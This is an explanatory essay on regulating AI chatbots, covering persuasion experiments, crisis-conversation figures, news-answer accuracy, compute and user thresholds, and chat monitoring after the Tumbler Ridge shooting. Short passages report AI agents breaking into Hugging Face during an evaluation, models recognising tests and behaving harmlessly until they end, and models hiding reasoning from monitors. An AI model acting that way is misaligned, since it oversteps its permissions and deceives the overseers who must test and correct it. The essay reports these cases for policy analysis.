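*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports on experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for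 seven, or about nine minutes.

Compared with the control group, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

For a study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 American citizens before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that roughly a third of the effect lasted a month. The chatbots had more effect on people who had opposed the candidate than on existing supporters. The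 effect was more than 10 points when chatbots argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because voters had firmer views on Trump than on psychedelics.

Vargiu and Nai compare this with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison slightly understates the relative effect of advertising, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will almost certainly vote the same way as before.

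*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a more direct comparison, from two experiments with 19,145 participants in all. In the first, chatbots raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for immigrants living in the country illegally by 20 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the video may have been more persuasive per minute of attention, since it lasted no more than a minute, while the typical participant in the chatbot group read about 600 words and wrote nearly 70.

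Newer work has also measured what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, which meant giving their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A slanted chatbot might therefore affect an election more by getting one side's supporters to vote than by converting the other side's.

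### Model size, training and personal data

A threshold based on training compute might not identify the most persuasive models, because persuasiveness also depends on how a model is trained after the initial, compute-heavy stage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. That is more than the 3.2 points that the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

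They also raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its training had used less than a tenth of the compute at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. They concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That may be true, but their small model relied on a large one, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, to choose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn.

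Personalisation mattered much less than many people fear. Giving the model details such as the participant's initial opinion, age and party added less than half a point on average. Telling it to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, but less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, against 78% with other instructions. The inaccuracy does not seem to have caused the gain in persuasiveness, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

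These findings don't all hold for other models. Chen and colleagues found that a similar instruction to use facts cut GPT-5's persuasive effect from about 20 percentage points to 11 but made Claude slightly more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailoring a message adds little, but that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

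Persuasiveness is therefore a capability, but training compute is a poor measure of it. A regulator would have to test for it, and test again whenever the company retrained the model.

### From the survey to the election

The experiments probably overstate how much chatbots change people's opinions in ordinary life. Researchers paid people to take part and told the models to persuade them. In Lin's study, the participants also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Outside a survey, people can ignore politics, and they also hear opposing views. The petition researchers think the main obstacle to persuasion may be getting people to engage.

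A political campaign has to pay for voters' attention, but the largest chatbots already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people open ChatGPT each week on their own, though most of them want help with something other than politics. Suppose a slanted chatbot could move opinion by 10 points in a long political conversation, but only 2% of its users had one. The average shift across all users would be 0.2 points. If 40% of the effect remained after a month, it would then be 0.08 points.

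A small shift in votes can decide a close election, so the harm a slanted chatbot does there is not proportional to its audience. Suppose a candidate leads by 100,000 votes in a country with 10 million voters, and the chatbot converts 1 in 100 of the voters who discuss the election with it. Each convert narrows the gap by two votes. If the chatbot talks to 1 million voters, it converts 10,000 and the same candidate wins. To change the result, it must talk to more than 5 million. Below that point it does no harm to the outcome, and above it the harm is very large, which is about the best argument for a user threshold. But that point depends on how many people discuss politics with the chatbot and on the margin, which nobody knows before the votes are counted.

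Rival campaigns' advertisements also partly cancel each other out, whereas a slant in one company's model pushes all its users the same way. The effect might be smaller if people knew about the slant. In an experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive with people who had first read that its training data favoured the other party. A bias that nobody had noticed would not be weakened in this way, so requiring companies to test for slant and publish the results could reduce the harm even before they fixed their models.

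### More than a million people in crisis each week

Even a very low rate of harm can affect many people when a system is widely used. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Dataconomy, 2025), so that was about 1.2 million people. An estimated 0.07%, or 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, and if the rate for suicidal planning or intent were still 0.15%, that would be 1.8 million people.

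These are rough estimates. Such conversations are rare, so small changes in method can change the totals a lot. OpenAI also accepted some false alarms so that it would miss fewer real cases.

The figures also count people in distress, whatever the cause. In an American government survey for 2022, about 1.5% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. A yearly share can't be compared directly with a weekly one, but any service with 800 million users would include many people in crisis even if it had never made anyone feel worse. The 1.2 million is therefore a measure of how many vulnerable people depend on ChatGPT's answers being good, not an estimate of how many it has hurt. A calm reply and a helpline number may have helped some of them.

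Those answers depend on shared safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because a classifier, the software that flags dangerous messages, underestimated its severity, and has promised to make the safeguards more reliable in long conversations. One badly set classifier can fail people in many countries at once, without any of them knowing about the others.

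A fix also reaches every user. OpenAI estimated that after an update, GPT-5 gave 65% fewer responses that broke its rules on self-harm and suicide. On deliberately difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test, and the clinicians it hired agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which responses were acceptable. OpenAI later introduced "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT detect warning signs across several conversations.

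Total harm can fall while an audience grows. If the 65% reduction lasted and harm per user fell by the same proportion, growth from 800 million users to 1.2 billion would leave total harm at about half its earlier level (1.5 × 0.35 ≈ 0.53). Both conditions are doubtful.

### Wrong answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how well four AI assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, according to the union's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

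The 45% figure covers serious problems of several kinds, not only inaccuracy. The most common was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, for instance when the cited page did not support the claim. Serious accuracy problems affected 20%. The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they have an interest in the result, and they did not put the same questions to a search engine or a newspaper for comparison.

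The error rates had no obvious connection with audience size. ChatGPT, which had by far the largest audience, had significant problems in 36% of its answers, close to Copilot's 37% and Perplexity's 30%. Gemini had them in 76%, mostly because of its sourcing. For a given error rate, the number of bad answers grows with the number of news questions, which is much smaller than the number of users. A 48-country survey cited by the EBU found that 7% of people used AI assistants for news each week.

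Some errors in AI answers about the news affect many users at once. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. People who ask about a fast-moving disaster are therefore likely to get bad answers when they most need good ones.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a more recent British test, found both separate and shared faults. Fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Some answers changed from day to day, so whether a user got a correct one was partly luck. But several chatbots also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. This would repeatedly mislead people in Scotland or Wales while most people in England noticed nothing, and an average error rate for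 the whole UK could hide that difference.

These results may not last. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. Full Fact also found many answers reliable.

### Grave harm with few users

Small companion services are the best evidence against regulating AI systems by reach alone. In 2023 a Belgian man took his own life after six weeks of conversations about climate change with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow told the newspaper *La Libre* that he would still be alive without the chatbot. Chai reportedly had about 5 million users worldwide, far below the Digital Services Act's threshold.

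On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with a companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. Chail was seriously mentally ill, and no one can know what he would have done without the app. The Queen was not a Replika user, so a count of the app's users would have left out someone at risk.

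Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and people mostly learn about such cases from grieving families and criminal trials. Still, there are reasons to suspect that the risk per user is higher on companion apps, which attract lonely people and make money when users become attached. A small company running such an app may also have nobody working full-time on safety.

Suppose a companion app with 100,000 users seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of them, and a general chatbot with 1 billion users seriously harms 1 in a million. The app harms 100 people and the chatbot harms 1,000. A regulator with limited staff who wants to prevent the most harm should start with the chatbot. But a parent whose child is choosing between them should worry more about the app, because the risk to each user is a thousand times higher. A law that covers only services with many users serves the regulator's goal but leaves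 children on the smaller app unprotected, unless some basic duties apply to services of every size.

### Benefits grow with use too

The good a chatbot does grows with its number of users, as does the harm. When NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A person who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore be better informed about foreign propaganda, even if the chatbot gets some things wrong.

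The power to persuade can also do good. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a version of GPT-4 talk to people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in an online political argument an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though neither changed position on the issue.

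If an AI system's harms and benefits both grow in proportion to its use, a larger audience makes its net effect larger but doesn't change whether it does more good than harm. A law that only made a good chatbot less popular would reduce its benefits along with its harms, and some of its users would move to worse sources.

Fixing a fault in an AI system helps everyone who uses it, so the cost per person protected falls as the number of users grows. Suppose a €1 million test finds a fault that would harm 1 in 10,000 users, and the company fixes it. With 100 million users, the test prevents harm to 10,000 people at a cost of €100 each. With 100,000 users, it prevents harm to ten people at €100,000 each. That can still be worth paying to prevent a death, but it would be hard to justify for a misleading answer about the news.

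## What do rules based on capability catch that rules based on reach would miss?

A rule that applies only above a certain number of users never covers a model that only its developer's staff can use, and some of the most capable models are now in that position. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models that are "far more powerful" than their public ones. Its more than two dozen sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

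Supporters of capability-based rules point to harms that a single user could cause with a model, such as an attack with a pathogen. A model can also do damage before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an internal evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Rules based on capability can also apply earlier. A company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts and test its abilities when training ends, but it can count users only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a law can't easily require a precaution before anyone knows whether the law applies. The precaution that supporters of AI rules most want is testing before release, which a user count would trigger too late.

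Mills also reports a debate about whether companies should keep their future top models internal permanently. A law based on reach would never cover those models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Three laws that count computation

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all address dangerous capabilities, but they identify the models that have them mainly by training compute. A common estimate of a language model's training compute is 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) applies this formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. The result is about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold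 of 10^25 and about a third of the 10^26 that both American states use.

The table compares the three laws, using the EU duties listed in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the amended RAISE Act from the New York State Senate.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
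|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Duties above it | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | The same as California |
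| Further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | None | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, report to the state on risks from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
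| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Under either American law, a company's duties don't depend on how many users it has. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so it must produce the same report whether it has one customer or a hundred million. Some duties begin before deployment, because a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. A large frontier developer must assess the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and normally send California a summary every three months.

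Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Bad advice about antibiotics would not qualify even if it hurt a million people, because it would hurt them in separate incidents and in none of these ways. The laws therefore leave out most of the harms that a user threshold is meant to address.

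New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses California's thresholds but also creates an oversight office that can write further rules. A bill introduced in May, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would add outside checks on whether companies comply.

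### A break-in that the law did not cover

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it did not cover the incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

A compute threshold can pick out the right company, but the law can still miss a warning sign because its definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers disasters. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, and a risk must meet a high minimum to be catastrophic. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

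Lawmakers had also weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The next month Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

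Congress could override both states' laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

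### Is computation a good measure of danger?

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, because companies keep training bigger ones. In April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two with more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 165 models will be above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and that 81 will be above 10^26. Kumar and Manning projected that the total computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold each year, then divided the part used for training among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

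The EU's actual caseload could be larger or smaller than the forecast, which includes models that companies may never offer in Europe and leaves out models that other firms make by modifying existing ones.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would be much easier for a regulator to plan for, but it could stop covering older models that are still dangerous. If a model can help someone make a pathogen in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, when much larger models exist. A moving threshold is therefore better suited to studying unfamiliar abilities than to containing known dangers.

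Small models with dangerous abilities are a bigger problem for a compute threshold than large harmless ones. Training methods improve, so a given ability takes less compute each year. If that amount fell by a factor of three annually, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years (10^26 ÷ 3^4), which is below every threshold in the table.

Distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs, also saves compute. An earlier version of the RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the final definition does not mention them. Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the thresholds but adjust them to account for such savings.

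A model can also perform better by using more computation to answer, for instance by trying several solutions and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. The EU AI Act's threshold does not count the computation used to answer. Lawmakers could set a second threshold for it, but Osogami explains that this would be difficult because it is unclear where one run ends and another begins. An agent may use stored results from one task in the next, and several agents may share the work.

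### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but reply that compute is only a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues argue that compute can be measured fairly reliably, that a company can estimate it in advance, and that data centre operators may be able to check the figure. They conclude that lawmakers should not use it alone, but that it can help them identify, with little effort, models that deserve a closer look. Ansari reaches much the same conclusion.

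This answers the complaint that 165 models are too many well enough, since regulators and companies have wasted only some time if most of them turn out to be harmless. It works less well for small models, because a dangerous model that the filter misses is never examined closely. The filter still helps if each dangerous ability appears first in a very large model, since regulators then have some warning before smaller models acquire it, though how much depends on how fast costs fall.

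The EU AI Act works more like a filter than the American laws do. In the EU, a company above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. SB 53 provides for neither. In the bill's findings, California's legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it cannot adopt them itself.

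Rules based on capability also need reliable tests. Bommasani and colleagues note that it is unclear which tests of dangerous abilities deserve trust. Osogami warns that an agent may recognise a test and behave harmlessly until it is over. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it. Test results may therefore understate what a model can do, whereas a company's estimate of the compute used to train the model does not depend on the model's behaviour.

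### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can count the users of these open-weight models, because one download may serve a single student or a company with a million customers, and people can pass copies on. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not know how widely people use their models, especially open ones. The monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose would cover a company that offers an open model to the public, but not a person running one at home.

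Someone who runs a model on their own laptop has more privacy than any ChatGPT user. If they ask it about leftover antibiotics, no company receives the question or keeps a record that a court could demand. This also leaves a regulator with no usage records to count when measuring the model's reach.

Outsiders can check an open model's capability more easily than its reach, because they can download the model and test it without the developer's permission. SB 53 also applies to a large enough open model before anyone has downloaded it, because the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying and modification. The developer must therefore publish its report by the time of release.

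A developer can do very little about an open model after releasing it. OpenAI was able to withdraw the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, but nobody can recall a model from thousands of private computers. Ansari points out that people can also retrain an open model in ways that remove its built-in safeguards. The assessment before release therefore matters more for an open model than for one that stays on the company's servers, and it has to consider what the model could do without those safeguards.

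Small open models can also do harm that neither kind of threshold would detect. Eliza, the companion chatbot that a Belgian man talked to before his suicide in 2023, reportedly ran on a version of GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Training GPT-J took roughly 1.5 × 10^22 operations, about 0.15% of the EU's threshold. EleutherAI could not know how many people were using its model through other companies' apps.

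### Regulating the company or the use

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that lawmakers regulate frontier AI companies instead of individual models. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its research and what it does with models it has not released. One possible trigger for regulation is a company's spending on AI research and development. This trigger would cover a company between large training runs, and it would not depend on how the company divided its computation between training and use.

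Bommasani and colleagues are wary of company-level triggers, mainly generic ones such as the number of employees. An employee threshold could miss a fairly small firm that builds an influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. It could also cover a huge bank or carmaker that is only experimenting with AI. A trigger based on AI development spending would avoid most of these problems, although it would still miss a small team that built a dangerous model cheaply.

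SB 53 and the RAISE Act add a generic trigger of this kind, a revenue threshold, to a compute threshold. A well-funded laboratory that had trained a very capable model but sold nothing would owe only the lighter duties. In New York, it would have to report incidents but would not face the fines for failing to do so, which apply only to large developers. The revenue threshold also reintroduces a rough measure of reach, since a company with more paying users usually earns more.

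Other rules depend on what people use AI for. The EU AI Act will impose duties for uses it lists as "high-risk", such as ranking job applicants, regardless of the model's size or number of users. This makes sense where a single decision can do serious harm. If a hospital uses software to decide which patients need urgent care, its patients deserve a tested system even if no other hospital uses it.

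Use-based rules work less well for general chatbots, because the user decides what each conversation is about. The same app may draft a wedding speech and interpret a blood test. A law that treated any medical question as medical use would cover every general chatbot, while a law that covered only products sold as medical would miss most of the medical advice people get from AI. Use-based rules also do nothing about attackers who don't declare their purpose.

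Osogami suggests a trigger based on autonomy, meaning how many steps an AI agent takes without human approval. If experience shows that sequences of a certain length are very safe, regulators would allow slightly longer ones. This trigger would cover a small model running for days, which a compute threshold would miss, and it would also apply inside a laboratory. But the number of steps is a crude measure of danger, since an agent might take 10,000 steps to sort a photo collection and only one to send a company's savings to the wrong account.

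### Matching the threshold to the purpose

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to decide what a rule is for before choosing its threshold. If the rule is meant to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, the natural trigger is the results of tests for those abilities. If it is meant to deal with large-scale disruption from widespread adoption, the natural trigger is a measure of impact, such as the number of users or the kinds of decisions the model affects. If it is meant to spare start-ups paperwork, revenue or staff numbers may be enough.

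They add practical tests, including when a company can find out whether a rule covers it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The table applies these two tests to five triggers and gives a case that each trigger would miss.

| Trigger | When the company knows | Who else can check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Data centre operators, in part | A small model with a dangerous ability |
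| Capability tests | After training | Outside testers, if they have access | An ability that the model hides or nobody tests for |
| Number of users | After release | Market researchers, roughly | An unreleased model |
| Spending on AI development | When it sets its budget | Auditors | A dangerous model built cheaply |
| Particular use | When someone adopts the model for that use | The people affected, if someone tells them | The same use through a general chatbot |

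The third column matters because companies may decide that a rule does not apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York City law on automated hiring tools that left this decision to employers. Researchers checked 391 employers there and found that only 18 had published audits. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell which.

No single trigger does well in every column, which is why Bommasani and colleagues reject using one threshold for all purposes. They cite the EU AI Act as a more flexible design because the Commission can consider factors other than training compute, and a panel of scientists can alert it to a risky model that falls below every threshold in the law. They also recommend that lawmakers provide a way to replace the measure itself, because raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would not help if training compute stopped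 indicating which models are dangerous.

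## Can a widely used chatbot be supervised without reading private conversations?

Whichever threshold is used to place extra duties on a chatbot, a regulator then has to find out what the chatbot tells people. A broadcasting regulator can record a programme, but nearly every chatbot answer goes to one person in private. Duties on mass services depend on the company and its auditors being able to inspect content, while correspondence law forbids routine inspection. If a regulator demanded a sample of ChatGPT's medical advice, the sample would contain many symptoms described by real users.

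Providers already inspect chats, mostly with software and sometimes with human reviewers. The dispute is therefore about what they should do with what they find, and how much a regulator could learn without those findings.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She went on to kill five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then killed herself, according to the broadcaster DW.

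OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts eight months earlier. Its vice-president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon:

1. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account.
2. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police.
3. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its rules on use.
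4. It did not tell the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

The flagged posts included scenarios of gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in insauga's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* (2026). Van Rootselaar also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police published her name.

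By the time of the letter, OpenAI had changed its criteria for reporting users. It now allows that someone planning violence may not mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI found the June account today, it would report it.

Solomon wanted a new rule for future cases and also asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to review old cases under the new criteria and to set up a direct contact with the federal police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. In April, Solomon announced that Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" (meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*,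 2026).

British Columbia went further in September and sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, as Tech Times UK reported in *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Its attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

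Most of these demands concern what OpenAI does after its software has flagged someone. That is sensible, because the software worked in June 2025, and people applying a company rule decided not to call the police. The safety institute can examine such a rule without seeing any chats. Reviewing a year of old flags, however, means that OpenAI's staff read many more private conversations.

OpenAI has treated suicide differently from violence. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month it made an exception for users under 18. It would try to contact their parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities. American law requires companies to report child abuse images they find, but not to search for them.

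Users have little idea who may see their chats. Christakis (2026) compared five providers in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and found that they disclose too little about the contractors who handle conversations, sometimes for safety audits.

### Who gets reported?

People who favour monitoring argue that a company should not be able to keep quiet about a warning it has seen. Some professionals already have a similar legal duty. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976 California's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient.

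A therapist knows each of a few dozen patients, but a chatbot's provider has to pick out the dangerous person from users who include crime novelists and teenagers showing off. Suppose that one in 10 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 120 people, is planning an attack, and that software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. At these invented rates, it would flag 108 people planning attacks and about 1.2 million other people every week.

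If a reviewer spent five minutes on each case, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time staff. If the reviewers recognised every real planner and wrongly reported one in 1,000 of the rest, the police would receive about 1,300 reports a week, of which one in twelve would be real. Police forces would probably welcome tips that accurate. But strangers would also read the chats of 1.2 million people who had done nothing, and 1,200 of them would be reported to the police.

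Such mistakes can be serious. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

Lawsuits may also push companies to report too much. A company that stays silent before a shooting can expect lawsuits from victims' families and governments, whereas a novelist whom the police visit unnecessarily is much less likely to sue. The digital rights group EFF wants the police to get a warrant for chat logs, and wants companies to resist unlawful requests for bulk surveillance. A warrant requirement would not limit the reports companies choose to send, though.

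Reporting users to the police can also make people less safe. Someone who expects a chatbot to report them may not tell it about violent or suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot then can't suggest a helpline. The number of people who would hold back is unknown, and probably depends on how rare and predictable the reports are. A rule limited to imminent threats to life should deter fewer people than one that covers anything disturbing.

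### Europe's long dispute over scanning messages

The EU has argued for six years about a narrower kind of monitoring, the scanning of private messages for child sexual abuse. Since December 2020 its confidentiality rules have covered messaging and webmail, so companies that scanned them needed an exemption. Lawmakers passed a temporary one in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026.

On 26 March 2026 the Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exemption again (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and it lapsed. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that Europol's director expressed grave concern about losing the companies' reports. The centre-right EPP Group claimed that authorities were missing as many as 55,000 reports a day. That number is hard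 to believe for Europe alone, because the American clearing house that collects most companies' reports received about 20.5 million worldwide in 2024, or 56,000 a day. The group's other claim, that up to 99% of reports have come from voluntary searches, is a better argument for the exemption.

Lawmakers restored it in July, until 3 April 2028. The new text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets conditions for a company that wants to scan:

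- It may look only for child sexual abuse material and for grooming, meaning adults who approach children for sex.
- It may not scan audio, or any messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read.
- Software that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to deduce what the messages are about.
- A person must confirm suspected grooming, or an image that nobody has identified before, before the company reports it.
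- The company must tell users that it scans, handle complaints, publish its error rates and delete the data within 12 months.

The recitals acknowledge that even voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, the great majority of whom are never reported. The companies that scan voluntarily are Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

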